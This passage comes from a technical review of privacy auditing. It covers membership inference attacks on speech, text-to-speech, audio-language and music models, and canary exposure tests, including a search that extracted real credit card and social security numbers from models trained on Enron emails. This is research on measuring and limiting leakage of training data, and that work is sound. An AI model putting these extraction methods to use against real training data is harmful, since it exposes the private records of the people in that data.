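- **Transcription errors.** These are the word error rate, the counts of each type of error, the length of the transcript relative to the correct one, and the recogniser's confidence, for its four best guesses.
- **Losses.** One loss scores the correct transcript token by token. The other, called CTC loss, is based on the total probability of all the ways to line up the transcript with the audio.
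- **Losses with Gaussian noise.** The tester adds random noise to the whole recording. There are eight noise levels, the highest as loud as the speech, and four random versions of each. The features are the average and the spread of the losses at each level.
- **Losses with adversarial noise.** The tester uses the weights to find the small change to the audio that raises the loss fastest, and applies it at 16 strengths.

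The noise is meant to reveal how the loss behaves around a recording as well as on it. A random forest then learned to predict membership from the features of a reference model. In the most favourable case for the tester, the target itself served as the reference model. Each cell below contains the AUC and then the share of members caught at a 1% false positive rate:

| Features | Single recordings | Speakers |
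|---|---|---|
| Transcription errors | 0.760; 4.6% | 0.830; 11.8% |
| Losses | 0.933; 24.2% | 0.821; 9.2% |
| Losses, Gaussian noise | 0.928; 15.2% | 0.848; 13.4% |
| Losses, adversarial noise | 0.942; 22.5% | 0.806; 14.6% |
| Losses, both kinds of noise | 0.939; 17.9% | 0.835; 14.9% |

For single recordings, access to the losses accounted for most of the improvement in the attack. Adding noise raised the AUC by at most 0.009 and didn't increase the share of members caught at a 1% false positive rate. That share is uncertain because the test had only 500 non-members, so a 1% rate amounts to five recordings.

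An outside tester would have to train a separate reference model. Teixeira and colleagues tried one with the target's architecture (a transformer) and one with a different architecture (a conformer), both trained on 80 hours of other LibriSpeech recordings. These are the results for single recordings:

| Reference model | Transcription errors | Losses | Losses, both kinds of noise |
|---|---|---|---|
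| The target itself | 0.760; 4.6% | 0.933; 24.2% | 0.939; 17.9% |
| Same architecture | 0.773; 5.6% | 0.923; 0.0% | 0.930; 12.8% |
| Different architecture | 0.677; 2.6% | 0.804; 0.0% | 0.813; 6.0% |

Different training data hardly affected the AUC, but a different architecture lowered it considerably. In the case with an AUC of 0.923, the attack caught no members, probably because the forest gave its highest possible score to more than 1% of the non-members, so any threshold that met the target rate would label every recording a non-member. Thresholds also transferred poorly between architectures. With the conformer as reference and losses alone as features, the forest still ranked recordings fairly well (AUC 0.804), but only 57% of its classifications were correct at its standard threshold.

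The speaker test used recordings outside the training set and counted a recording as positive if the target model had trained on other recordings by the same person. In this test, losses predicted membership no better than transcription errors did. Teixeira and colleagues explain that training lowers the loss on specific recordings and doesn't deliberately adapt to speakers, so the loss on a new recording probably adds little information about the speaker beyond what the errors provide.

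Transcription errors identified member speakers (AUC 0.830) better than member recordings (0.760), which may be due to the design of the tests. The non-member recordings in the recording test came from speakers in the training set, whose voices the recogniser already transcribed well, while those in the speaker test came from new speakers. The design of the recording test also avoids the problem with LibriSpeech's official split. It is less clear whether the speaker test does, because Teixeira and colleagues don't state which part of LibriSpeech the new speakers came from.

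### Fine-tuned text-to-speech models

A modern text-to-speech model takes a text and a short reference recording and reads the text aloud in the reference voice. Companies fine-tune such models on private recordings to reproduce particular voices for audiobooks or voice assistants. In *Hearing the Whispers*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked three text-to-speech models, CosyVoice2, F5-TTS and XTTS-v2, using only the audio the models generated. They fine-tuned each model on part of VCTK and on part of a collection of British dialects.

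The tester has to decide which text and which reference recording to submit. Cai and colleagues compared five options for a tester who wants to know whether a particular recording was in the training set:

| Query | Text to read | Reference recording |
|---|---|---|
| Recitation | Full transcript | Full recording |
| Continuation | Second half of the transcript | First half of the recording |
| Partial reference | Transcript of a random clip | The same clip |
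| Audio perturbation | Full transcript | Full recording with added noise |
| Text perturbation | Transcript with half of the main words replaced by similar-sounding ones | Full recording |

In each case, the tester measures how closely the generated speech matches the real recording. Recitation can reveal membership even though the model receives the recording it has to reproduce, because a model that has trained on the recording tends to reproduce details such as the pauses and the exact rise and fall of the pitch. Without that training, it tends to copy only the voice and general style and read the sentence in a more generic way.

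Recitation gives the tester the most speech to compare, because the generated speech contains the same words as the whole recording. It also gives the model the most complete cue for reproducing what it has memorized. Cai and colleagues tested the effect of the cue by keeping the text fixed and supplying either half of the recording or all of it. Supplying the full recording raised the similarity for both members and non-members, and roughly doubled the gap between their averages, from 0.010 to 0.019.

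On CosyVoice2 fine-tuned on VCTK, recitation had an AUC of 0.896 for single recordings and identified 28.1% of members at a 1% false positive rate. Text perturbation came second, with 0.837 and 15.4%, and the other three queries had AUCs between 0.690 and 0.746. The choice of query mattered less for identifying speakers, where text perturbation was almost as good as recitation (0.971 against 0.980), because recognising a voice depends little on the exact words.

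Generated speech never has quite the same timing as the original. If the real speaker holds a vowel for six frames (short slices of audio) and the model for four, every later frame is compared with the wrong sound. The attack on single recordings corrects for this as follows:

1. Have the target recite the recording ten times, with different random seeds.
2. Convert the real and the generated speech into vectors with WavLM, a public speech encoder, keeping the vectors from all 24 of its layers.
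3. Match the frames with dynamic time warping. This method stretches and squeezes the generated speech, without changing the order of the sounds, to make the total difference from the original as small as possible.
4. Compute the similarity at every frame of the original.
5. Feed the similarities to a small network that has learned from a reference model what members look like. The reference model starts from the same public base model as the target but is fine-tuned on other speakers.

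Without alignment, the attack was close to chance. Shifting the whole generated recording gave an AUC of 0.807, stretching it evenly gave 0.697, and dynamic time warping gave 0.896.

The AUC for single recordings ranged from 0.80 to 0.90 across all three models and both collections. The attack had a similar detection rate at low false positive rates when all the non-members were other recordings by speakers from the training set, so speaker recognition alone cannot explain its success.

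The speaker attack is simpler and needs no reference model. The tester has the target recite three recordings of the person, joins the results, and uses an encoder trained to recognise voices to compare them with the joined originals. The recordings need not come from the training set. The AUC was lowest for XTTS-v2, at 0.841 on VCTK and 0.949 on the dialect collection. For the other two models, it was close to 1 on the dialect collection. On CosyVoice2 fine-tuned on VCTK, the attack identified 85.3% of members at a 1% false positive rate, and about 95% with seven to nine recordings per speaker.

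These speaker figures are less certain than they look because each target was tested on only 50 speakers, members and non-members combined. A false positive rate of 1% therefore corresponds to less than one person. Reporting such a rate required drawing several test cases from each speaker, and these cases are not independent. Some voices are also easier to copy than others, and with so few speakers, a random split could put more of the easy voices among either the members or the non-members. Running the same queries on the base model before fine-tuning would have controlled for this.

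Leakage began early in fine-tuning and kept growing. After 2,500 training steps, the attack on single recordings had an AUC of 0.692 and identified 3.9% of members at a 1% false positive rate. It identified 28.1% after 50,000 steps and 40.6% after 100,000. Stopping early reduced the AUC to 0.748 for recordings but only to 0.900 for speakers.

In CosyVoice2, speaker leakage seems to come from the part that produces the sound, and recording leakage from the language model that plans the speech. Fine-tuning only the sound-producing part left the speaker attack almost as strong as before but reduced the AUC for recordings to 0.685. Fine-tuning only the language model had the opposite effect, with an AUC of 0.728 for speakers and 0.818 for recordings.

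Recordings with less silence were easier to detect. The AUC was 0.943 for recordings with less than 20% silence and 0.748 for those with more than 60%. Longer recordings and those with more high-frequency sounds, such as "s" and "f", were also easier to detect.

Cai and colleagues also fine-tuned CosyVoice2 with differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any one record can influence the model. This brought both attacks close to chance, with AUCs between 0.518 and 0.543. They warn that the method usually lowers speech quality but don't report by how much.

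### Audio language models

An audio language model takes a recording and a written instruction and answers in text, for example by transcribing speech, describing a street scene or naming an instrument. Dong and colleagues attacked two such models whose training data is published, Audio Flamingo 3 and Music Flamingo. They used the official training sets of eight collections as members and the official test sets as non-members.

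The attack doesn't need the correct transcript. The model first produces its own answer, and the tester then computes the probabilities it assigns to the tokens of that answer. From these the tester derives 30 scores, including perplexity, zlib and several versions of Min-K%, and a simple classifier combines them. The blind baselines used the length and file size of the recordings, the words in their transcripts, or acoustic features such as pitch and loudness. The last column below contains the result of the best one:

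| Collection | Content | Attack on Audio Flamingo 3 (AUC) | Attack on Music Flamingo (AUC) | Best blind baseline (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech | Audiobooks | 0.938 | 0.709 | 1.000 |
| GigaSpeech | Mixed speech | 0.876 | 0.905 | 0.789 |
| TED-LIUM | TED talks | 0.700 | 0.689 | 0.987 |
| VoxPopuli | Political speeches | 0.620 | 0.681 | 0.667 |
| NSynth | Single musical notes | 0.623 | 0.621 | 0.627 |
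| CochlScene | Background sounds | 0.573 | 0.604 | 0.653 |
| Clotho | Sounds with captions | 0.524 | 0.489 | 0.511 |
| SPGISpeech | Financial calls | 0.519 | 0.507 | 0.520 |

Differences between the two groups of recordings could explain the apparently severe leakage on LibriSpeech. In the baselines, length and file size separated the groups perfectly, and acoustic features alone had an AUC of 0.998. The attack's scores for Audio Flamingo 3 were also strongly correlated with those of the acoustic baseline (0.78). Another check applied the attack to pairs of training collections, in which every recording was a member, and it separated some pairs perfectly. The scores can evidently detect a recording's source, whether or not they detect membership.

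The attack performed near chance on SPGISpeech and Clotho, as did the blind baselines. Dong and colleagues take this as a sign that the models protect individual recordings well, which is too strong a conclusion because the attack used no reference models. Similar attacks on text models also tend to fail on matched data, yet Hayes and colleagues found a real signal on such data with LiRA, which uses reference models. The attack clearly beat every baseline for both models only on GigaSpeech. This could be leakage, but GigaSpeech's training and test transcripts follow different standards, and simple baselines may miss part of that difference.

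Dong and colleagues then asked what the models had memorized. They repeated the attack on four collections after replacing each recording with silence, random noise, or a synthetic version. For speech, they used a text-to-speech model to generate the same words in a standard voice. For Clotho, they used another model to generate sounds from the captions. They left NSynth out of the synthetic test. They reasoned that if a model had memorized only the text, the attack should still work without the original recording.

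| Collection | Original | Silence | Noise | Synthetic version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VoxPopuli | 0.620; 0.681 | 0.521; 0.516 | 0.539; 0.516 | 0.484; 0.498 |
| NSynth | 0.623; 0.621 | 0.500; 0.481 | 0.488; 0.490 | – |
| Clotho | 0.524; 0.489 | 0.512; 0.492 | 0.492; 0.517 | 0.479; 0.500 |
| SPGISpeech | 0.519; 0.507 | 0.494; 0.503 | 0.503; 0.512 | 0.498; 0.494 |

Each cell lists the AUC for Audio Flamingo 3, then Music Flamingo. The attack's AUC fell to about chance in all the altered versions, and Dong and colleagues conclude that the models memorize particular voices paired with particular words, not either one separately. If so, the main privacy risk would be that a model links a person to something they said.

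The evidence for this is weak. On SPGISpeech and Clotho, the attack was already close to chance with the original audio. With 1,000 to 2,500 recordings in each group, the standard error of an AUC near 0.5 is about 0.01, which is as large as many of the differences in those rows. The larger drops come from VoxPopuli and NSynth, where acoustic features alone separated members from non-members about as well as the attack did. Replacing the audio also removes those acoustic differences, so the attack would have failed even if it had never detected memorization. NSynth also contains no speech, so its results can't show anything about voices and words.

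On VoxPopuli, the attack's scores were hardly correlated with those of the acoustic baseline (0.07 and 0.08), so the two may have detected different things, which favours Dong and colleagues. But the synthetic version changes the voice, microphone, room and timing at once. Testing whether the voice matters would require changing only the voice, or keeping the voice and recording conditions and changing the words.

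### Generated music

Chow, Samiullah and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Membership Inference on Generative Music*, tested MuseGAN, an older model that writes pieces for five instruments as notes on a grid rather than as audio. Its generator composes, and its discriminator learns to distinguish real pieces from generated ones. The researchers trained one version on a random half of a collection of 21,425 pieces. To encourage overfitting, they trained another on a tenth of the collection for ten times as many steps.

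Their first attack used the discriminator, which requires access to the model's internals. They cut the pieces into samples, ranked all samples by the discriminator's score for how real they were, and flagged the highest-ranked ones, as many as there were members. On the first version, 50.4% of the flagged samples were members on average, about the same as the share of members in the whole pool.

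On the overfitted version, the figure was 11%, again about what random guessing would achieve, since only 10% of that pool were members. Chow and colleagues nevertheless describe this as even worse performance. The attack's 82% accuracy on this version is no better evidence, because always answering "non-member" would have been 90% accurate.

The other attack used only the generator's output. It flagged a sample as a member if many generated samples were close to it. Half the candidates were members, and the attack was right about half the time, which is no better than guessing. A variant that chose which of two sets was the training set was always right, but each of those results came from a single comparison of the same two sets, so the perfect score is weak evidence that it works.

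Chow and colleagues suggest that music may be resistant to membership inference, but they also point out that their measure of similarity, which compared the grids cell by cell, was crude. If a generated piece repeats a training melody one semitone higher, hardly any of the notes fall in the same cells, so the two score as unrelated even though a listener would recognise the tune. They also cite a finding that about 10% of certain outputs from MusicLM, a more recent model that generates sound, closely resembled training data. The failure of two simple attacks on MuseGAN is therefore poor evidence that current music generators don't reveal their training data.

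## Planting secrets and measuring their exposure

In many of the audio experiments, members and non-members differed in other ways besides membership. A canary avoids this problem because it differs from the other possible secrets only in that the model trained on it. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini and colleagues introduced canaries to measure unintended memorization, which they define as a model learning details irrelevant to its task.

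### How to run the test

The test has five steps:

1. Choose a format with gaps, such as "The random number is" followed by nine gaps for digits. This format has 10⁹ possible fillings.
2. Draw one filling at random. The completed sentence, for example "The random number is 281265017", is the canary.
3. Insert the canary into the training data a chosen number of times. Real secrets can also occur more than once, so it helps to plant several canaries, some of them once and others tens or thousands of times.
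4. Train the model with exactly the same settings as the final product, since most of them can affect how much it memorizes.
5. Compute the log-perplexity of the sentence with every possible filling, and count the fillings whose log-perplexity is no higher than the canary's. This count, which includes the canary itself, is the canary's rank.

Carlini and colleagues planted this canary in the Penn Treebank, a 5-megabyte collection of financial news. They trained a small network to predict the text one character at a time and then ranked all billion numbers. These were the five most likely:

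| Number | Log-perplexity (bits) |
|---|---|
| 281265017 (planted) | 14.63 |
| 281265117 | 18.56 |
| 281265011 | 19.01 |
| 286265117 | 20.65 |
| 528126501 | 20.88 |

The planted number ranked first, and the model assigned it about 15 times the probability of the runner-up. The other top-ranked numbers were near copies of it, with one or two digits changed or the whole sequence shifted by one place. The network was too small to have stored all its training text. It had about 600,000 weights, and the planted number still ranked first after the researchers compressed each weight to 8 bits, which made the network about a third the size of the compressed news articles.

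### From rank to exposure

Exposure measures how much the model helps someone who is trying to guess the secret. Suppose there are N possible fillings. Without the model, an attacker can only try them in some arbitrary order, which takes about N/2 guesses on average. With the model, the attacker can start with the filling that has the lowest log-perplexity and work upwards, and will reach the secret after as many guesses as its rank. The model therefore reduces the work by a factor of

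(N/2) ÷ rank

The base-2 logarithm of this factor is log₂ N − log₂ rank − 1. Carlini and colleagues dropped the final 1 for convenience and defined

exposure = log₂ N − log₂ rank

With a billion possible fillings, the values are:

| Rank of the planted secret | Exposure (bits) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 29.9 |
| 1,000 | 19.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 10.0 |
| 500,000,000 | 1.0 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0 |

At rank 1,000, for example, the attacker needs 1,000 guesses instead of 500 million. That is 500,000 (2^18.9) times fewer, and adding the 1 back gives an exposure of 19.9.

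The maximum exposure depends on the number of possible fillings, so exposures for different formats aren't directly comparable. An exposure of 13 is almost the maximum for a four-digit code (13.3), and means that the code is the most likely filling or close to it. For a nine-digit number with the same exposure, an attacker would still have to try about 120,000 candidates.

A canary that the model has not memorized is equally likely to have any rank, so its exposure is rarely zero. Jagielski (2023), in *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure*, calculates that chance alone gives a median exposure of 1 and a mean of about 1.44, and that a quarter of canaries exceed 2. The probability that an unmemorized canary has an exposure of at least e bits is about 2⁻ᵉ. An exposure of 3 for a single canary could therefore easily be luck, while an exposure of 10 or more would occur by chance for only about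 1 in 1,000 canaries.

A tester can also convert exposure into error rates for membership inference. Suppose the tester plants many canaries, and their median exposure is 8. If the tester flags every sequence with a lower loss than the median canary, the attack catches half of the canaries and wrongly flags 2⁻⁸, or 0.4%, of the unplanted sequences.

Jagielski uses this relation to check claims of differential privacy, which caps the ratio of the true positive rate to the false positive rate at e^ε. The median exposure of 8 therefore implies that ε is at least ln 2 × (8 − 1), or about 4.9. If the tester planted each canary ten times, the bound for a single record is a tenth of that. The tester has to allow for sampling error before treating either figure as a valid bound.

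### Two ways to estimate exposure

Computing the exact rank is practical only for short secrets. *Evaluating and testing unintended memorization in neural networks* (Carlini, 2019) estimates that trying all nine-digit numbers takes a few hours on one graphics processor, while trying all 16-digit card numbers would take thousands of years. For longer secrets, the tester has to estimate the rank.

The simpler method is random sampling. The rank divided by N is the share of fillings that are at least as likely as the canary, so

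exposure = −log₂(share of fillings at least as likely as the canary)

The tester can estimate this share from a random sample. If 20 out of 10,000 random fillings are at least as likely as the canary, the share is 0.2% and the exposure is about 9. If none are, the tester learns only that the exposure is probably above about 13. A sample of n fillings can't measure exposures above about log₂ n, so sampling fails for the most strongly memorized secrets.

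The other method fits a curve to the sampled log-perplexities and extrapolates. Carlini and colleagues used a skew-normal distribution, a bell curve that can lean to one side. The area under the curve to the left of the canary's log-perplexity is the estimated share of more likely fillings. The resulting exposure estimate has no upper limit. If the area is 2⁻³⁵, the estimated exposure is 35, even though the true value for a nine-digit number can't exceed 29.9. Values above the maximum are still informative because they distinguish a canary whose log-perplexity is far below that of every other filling from one whose log-perplexity is only slightly lower than the next.

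The curve closely matched the log-perplexities of all billion numbers in the Penn Treebank experiment, and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on a million of them found no significant difference. However, that test is most sensitive near the middle of a distribution, whereas the exposure of a memorized canary depends on the extreme left tail. A smooth curve fitted to ordinary fillings may also not account for the near copies in the table of most likely numbers, because they owe their low log-perplexity to the canary.

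The choice of method seems to matter little for modest exposures. Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, got similar results from both methods when they used 256 unplanted canaries for comparison. They chose sampling because it was more efficient, although with 256 canaries it can't measure exposures above 8.

### Finding the secret without trying every filling

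The tester knows the canary and only has to rank it, whereas an attacker has to find it. The attacker could use a greedy search, which picks the most likely token at each step, but this can miss the most likely string. Carlini and colleagues illustrate the problem with two-letter strings. The model gives "a" a probability of 0.4 as the first letter and "b" a probability of 0.6. After "a", the next letter is "b" with probability 0.9, and after "b", both letters are equally likely. Greedy search therefore starts with "b" and finds a string with probability 0.3, missing "ab", which has probability 0.36.

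| String | Probability | Log-perplexity (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 | 4.64 |
| ab | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 | 1.47 |
| ba | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 1.74 |
| bb | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 1.74 |

A greedy search starts with "b" and never reaches "ab", the most likely string. The researchers instead arranged all partial strings as a tree, in which each branch adds a token and costs as many bits as the model's surprise at that token. The most likely string is then at the end of the cheapest path. To find it, they adapted Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest route through a network. In the example, it works like this:

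1. Compute the cost of the one-letter strings, which is 0.74 bits for "b" and 1.32 for "a".
2. Extend the cheaper one, "b". Both "ba" and "bb" cost 1.74.
3. The cheapest string not yet extended is now "a". Extending it gives "ab" at 1.47 and "aa" at 4.64.
4. The cheapest remaining string is "ab". It is complete, so the search ends.

The search can safely stop there because adding a token can never lower a string's total, so no other path can end up below 1.47 bits. This tree is so small that the search has to look at every string. In a large tree, it never extends most of the unlikely beginnings. For a fully memorized nine-digit canary, the search took about 100,000 queries instead of a billion. The more exposed the canary was, the fewer queries the search needed. When all strings are equally likely, the search saves almost no queries.

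Graphics processors can evaluate thousands of strings at once, so the researchers extended many of the most likely partial strings in parallel. This made the search 50 to 500 times faster, but the first complete string found was no longer certain to be the most likely one. So they ran the search for twice as long as it took to find the first complete string and then picked the most likely one found.

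They used the search to check whether high exposure means an attacker can extract the secret. They trained many models to the same test accuracy, with canaries drawn from about 2³⁰ possible fillings. The search always recovered the canary when its estimated exposure was above 33, and never when it was below 31.

These thresholds are higher than the true maximum of 30 because the estimates come from the fitted curve. The search looks for the most likely string, so it should find the canary only when the canary ranks first. On the fitted curve, the expected number of other fillings at least as likely as the canary is one at an estimated exposure of 30 and one eighth at 33. Extraction therefore began roughly where it should, or slightly later, perhaps because of the near copies. The experiment confirms that the estimate identifies top-ranked canaries well, but it doesn't show how easily someone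 with less access to the model could recover a secret.

### Results on models from 2018 and 2019

Most of the models that Carlini and colleagues tested were recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one token at a time. These are the main results with planted secrets:

| Model | Training data | Random part of the canary | Insertions | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small character-level model | 5 MB of financial news | 9 digits | 1 | over 30 (fully memorized) |
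| English–Vietnamese translation | 100,000 sentence pairs | 9 digits | 1 | about 10 |
| English–Vietnamese translation | 100,000 sentence pairs | 9 digits | 4 | about 30 (fully memorized) |
| Word-level language model | 500 MB of Wikipedia | 8 words | 5 | over 144 for the most accurate model (fully memorized) |
| Gmail's Smart Compose | Billions of word sequences from emails | 1 or 3 words | 10,000 | about 10 |

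The researchers also planted the sentence "My social security number is 078-05-1120" in the financial news data. When they typed the sentence up to the first two to four digits of the number, the small model completed it even with a greedy search, so an attacker who knew those digits wouldn't have needed the tree search.

For the translation model, the researchers planted an English sentence containing a random social security number, along with its Vietnamese translation. They changed the measure of surprise slightly, because a translation model bases each word on the words it has already written, and one early mistake can affect everything that follows. At each step, they gave the model the correct earlier words and measured surprise by the probability it assigned to the correct next word.

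In the Wikipedia experiment, the researchers trained many versions of the same model with different settings, inserting the canary five times in the training data for each. Accuracy and exposure were only weakly related. Some versions predicted text nearly as well as the most accurate one but memorized the canary much less. A developer could therefore use canaries to choose among settings that give similar accuracy.

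Exposure also depended on the type of model, its size and the batch size. Recurrent networks trained on the financial news had exposures of 35 to 38, while convolutional networks, which process text in overlapping windows, had exposures of 18 to 24. Each network had about 620,000 weights, but the convolutional networks predicted text less well, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. Larger networks memorized more, and networks trained on larger batches generally did too, even when their test loss was similar. In the largest network tested, raising the batch size from 16 to 128 increased the exposure from 6.4 to 35.4.

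### Smart Compose

Smart Compose suggests how to finish a sentence in Gmail, and Google trained it on the emails of millions of users. The canaries planted in its training data were five or seven random words long. The tester knew the first two and last two words and ranked the possibilities for the words between them. A canary that made up one in a billion training sequences had negligible exposure, and even 10,000 insertions raised exposure to only about 10.

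Exposure measures a canary's rank among the possible phrases, not its relative probability. An exposure of 10 means that about one filling in 1,000 was at least as likely as the canary. Carlini and colleagues instead describe it as the model being 1,000 times more likely to generate the canary than another random phrase. If three words are unknown and the vocabulary has 50,000 words, an attacker would still have about 120 billion phrases to try. As the researchers say, the canary was far out of reach of the tree search.

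The contrast with the translation model is smaller after adjusting for dataset size. Four insertions among 100,000 sentence pairs is one in 25,000, and 10,000 insertions among a billion sequences is one in 100,000. The researchers also point out that Smart Compose processed each canary fewer times than a model trained for many epochs would.

*Gmail Smart Compose* (2019), Google's paper on the product, states that the company used these methods to make sure the model memorized only common phrases used by several people, but it gives no figures. Carlini and colleagues add that such tests can help a developer set limits on rare sequences so that the model is "never at risk" of exposing one user's private text. A canary test can't guarantee that because, as Carlini explains, exposure gives a lower bound on memorization. Even when exposure is low, a stronger test might find more. The results are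 reassuring about random phrases at the frequencies tested, but they don't rule out memorization of other kinds of text.

### Real secrets in the Enron emails

The researchers also looked for secrets that occurred naturally in training data. They used the Enron collection, which contains several hundred thousand emails by employees of the bankrupt energy company. A US regulator made the emails public during its investigation, and some contain social security or credit card numbers. The researchers selected people who had sent at least one such number and trained a separate model on each person's emails.

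| Type of secret | Exposure of secrets extracted | Exposure of secrets not extracted |
|---|---|---|
| Credit card number | 52, 48 | 36, 29 |
| Social security number | 32 | 22, 16, 13, 13, 10 |

The search extracted three of the ten secrets within a few hours, using a local copy of each model. Carlini and colleagues describe all ten as heavily memorized, which fits the secrets with the highest exposure but overstates how well the model memorized those with the lowest. A social security number with an exposure of 10 is among the most likely 0.1% of candidates, but about a million others are at least as likely.

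The estimates are also approximate at the extremes. There are 10¹⁶ possible 16-digit numbers, so an exposure of 48 implies that about 35 of them were at least as likely as the real card number, yet the search identified it. Either the fitted curve was slightly off, or the search had fewer numbers to consider, since the last digit of a card number is a checksum.

The experiment shows that models can memorize secrets that occur naturally in their training data, not only planted canaries. But each model was trained on only 1.7 to 5.6 megabytes of one person's writing. The extraction rate would probably be much lower for a model trained on many people's emails, as the Smart Compose results suggest.

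### Memorization before overtraining

To see when memorization happens, Carlini and colleagues trained the small model on a tenth of the financial news and placed the canary near the beginning of each epoch. The canary's exposure jumped whenever the model trained on the batch containing it, then tended to drift down until the next epoch. Exposure was 3 after one epoch and 8 after three, by which point the model reduced the number of guesses an attacker would need by a factor of more than 100.

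Another experiment used only a twentieth of the text so that the model would soon overtrain. The loss on held-out text was lowest after ten epochs, and the canary's estimated exposure peaked at the same time. As the model then overtrained, its held-out loss rose and the exposure fell slightly. The canary still ranked first, so the decline made no practical difference.

The researchers suggest that memorization may be a necessary part of learning. A small network with a single canary is weak evidence for such a general claim, and in their own tests, networks trained with differential privacy learned to predict the text reasonably well with very little exposure of the canary.

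### Rank is not the chance of a leak

A secret can have high exposure even if an ordinary user is unlikely to see it. In the Penn Treebank experiment, the canary ranked first among a billion numbers. But the model's most likely next digit after "The random number is" was 0, and the canary starts with 2, so a user who accepted the top suggestion at each step would never have seen it.

The log-perplexity gives a rough idea of the probability. If the digits account for all 14.63 bits, a user who typed the opening words and let the model sample each character from its predicted probabilities would get the whole number about once in 25,000 tries, which is about 40,000 times as often as by blind guessing. The risk is much higher if the user already knows part of the secret. According to Carlini, the model completed the number correctly when given the first four digits.

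An outside attacker also has less information than the tester. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that their search requires access to the model's probabilities and knowledge of the surrounding text and the secret's format. In one of their experiments, knowing the text on both sides of a nine-digit canary raised its measured exposure from 6.1 to 7.5. Exposure was 11.1 for separate models trained on canaries with a dash between every two digits, which seems to conflict with the researchers' advice that the exact format makes little difference.

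*The Canary's Echo* (2025) explains that a model may memorize a very unusual canary and still be unlikely to produce it in normal use, because the canary doesn't fit any ordinary prompt. Testing what users will see therefore requires generating text and searching it for the secret, as well as measuring exposure.

### The same secret can have different exposures

Exposure also depends on how the tester plants the canary. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, fine-tuned current language models on records containing random four-digit codes, for which the maximum exposure is 13.3. They changed one aspect of the training at a time:

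| What changed | Model | Median exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Eight appearances, early or late in training | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.26 early; 6.80 late |
| Four appearances, with other canaries appearing equally often or at a range of frequencies | GPT-OSS-20B | 3.36 equally often; 13.29 at a range of frequencies |
| Code visible or hidden in the input during training | GPT-OSS-20B | below 1.2 after 64 appearances if visible; 13.29 after 16 if hidden |

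In all three comparisons, the researchers hid the code from the model when they measured exposure. The last comparison is the simplest to explain. The training records asked the model to write an answer containing the code, so when the code was also in the input, the model could copy it instead of memorizing it. The timing effect doesn't always hold, because late canaries had lower exposure than early ones when the learning rate (the size of each weight change) fell towards the end of training.

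A tester who plants codes where the model can copy them could therefore wrongly conclude that a training procedure is safe. Schwarzschild and colleagues also found that a model doesn't always write the top-ranked code when it picks the most likely token at each step, so they measured recovery separately.

### Random strings and private text

Carlini and colleagues recommend very unusual canaries for estimating the worst case and more typical text for the average case, on the assumption that models memorize unusual sequences most easily. *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models* (2019) supports that assumption, since phrases of rare words were easier to extract from its models than phrases whose words became steadily less common.

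In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 12B on the Enron emails and tried to detect which canaries they had planted. Strings of 60 random tokens were harder to detect than unusual text written by a language model, unless each canary appeared 30 times. The researchers trained only a small set of added weights, and they suggest that this kind of fine-tuning may lack the capacity to learn text too different from anything the model knows. If so, random strings would understate the worst-case risk.

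Kapelinski and Kreutz (2026), in *Decomposing Memorization Reduction in Privacy-Preserving Fine-Tuning of SLMs for CSIRTs*, found a similar pattern in records of computer vulnerabilities. They planted 20 identifiers, such as network addresses and server names, ten times each. Some were realistic, while others came from address ranges reserved for documentation. After ordinary fine-tuning, the realistic ones had a higher average exposure in three of the four models, for example 4.88 against 3.85 in Qwen3 1.7B. Exposure could not exceed 6.7 because they compared each identifier with only 100 variants. They suggest that the models had already learned the documentation addresses in pretraining and so assigned similar ones about equal probability. The difference is tentative because there were so few canaries.

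The Enron experiment is the most direct evidence that results for canaries apply to real secrets, but the secrets it tested were, like the canaries, strings of digits in a known format. Schwarzschild and colleagues consider random codes a reasonable substitute for social security numbers or addresses, but warn that models may not memorize facts about a person's life in the same way. A diagnosis, for example, has no fixed set of equally likely alternatives for a tester to rank it against.

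## Canary tests on speech recognisers and large language models

A good speech recogniser transcribes a random canary correctly even if it was not trained on the recording, because the recording supplies the words. Its error rate is therefore much the same on planted and unplanted sentences.

Wang, Thakkar and Mathews (2023), in *Unintended Memorization in Large ASR Models, and How to Mitigate It*, demonstrated the problem on two recognisers with 300 million and 600 million weights. They planted canaries, which were sentences of random words read by synthetic voices at a normal pace, and found that their exposure (a canary's rank among the alternatives, in bits) was low in both models.

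If a recogniser makes no mistakes on 30% of 20,000 unplanted sentences, even a fully memorized canary ties with 6,000 of them, because no canary can do better than a perfect transcript. Its exposure is then at most log₂(20,000 ÷ 6,000), or 1.7 bits, barely above the 1.44 bits expected by chance.

### Reference models that correct for difficulty

One way to rank canaries is by the model's loss, which can differ even between recordings it transcribes perfectly, corrected for how hard each recording is. In *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) trained eleven reference recognisers, each on a random 80% of LibriSpeech without the canaries. They subtracted the reference models' average loss on each canary from the target model's loss on it, then ranked the canaries by the difference.

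The researchers planted 320 canaries of seven or ten random words, with 1 to 20 copies of each. After 50,000 training steps, or roughly 360 passes over the data, they removed the canaries and continued training. The exposure of canaries with 20 copies fell from 14.0 at removal to 5.6 after another 10,000 steps, which made them about 330 times harder to guess. After 40,000 more steps it was about 2, only slightly higher than for canaries the model had never trained on. Canaries removed early are therefore a poor guide to how much the model memorises of the recordings used last in training.

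The drawback is the amount of extra training required. Wang and colleagues estimate that good calibration takes at least ten reference models, each trained in much the same way as the target.

### Speech at four times the normal speed

Wang and colleagues avoided reference models by making canaries that a recogniser can't transcribe unless it has trained on them. They needed such a test to evaluate gradient clipping, which limits how much a recording can change the weights. It works like this:

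1. Draw seven words at random from the 10,000 most common words in LibriSpeech.
2. Have a text-to-speech program read them in a male or female voice, at four times the normal speed.
3. Make 20 such canaries for each of five insertion counts (1, 2, 4, 8 and 16), and add them to the fine-tuning data with their correct transcripts.
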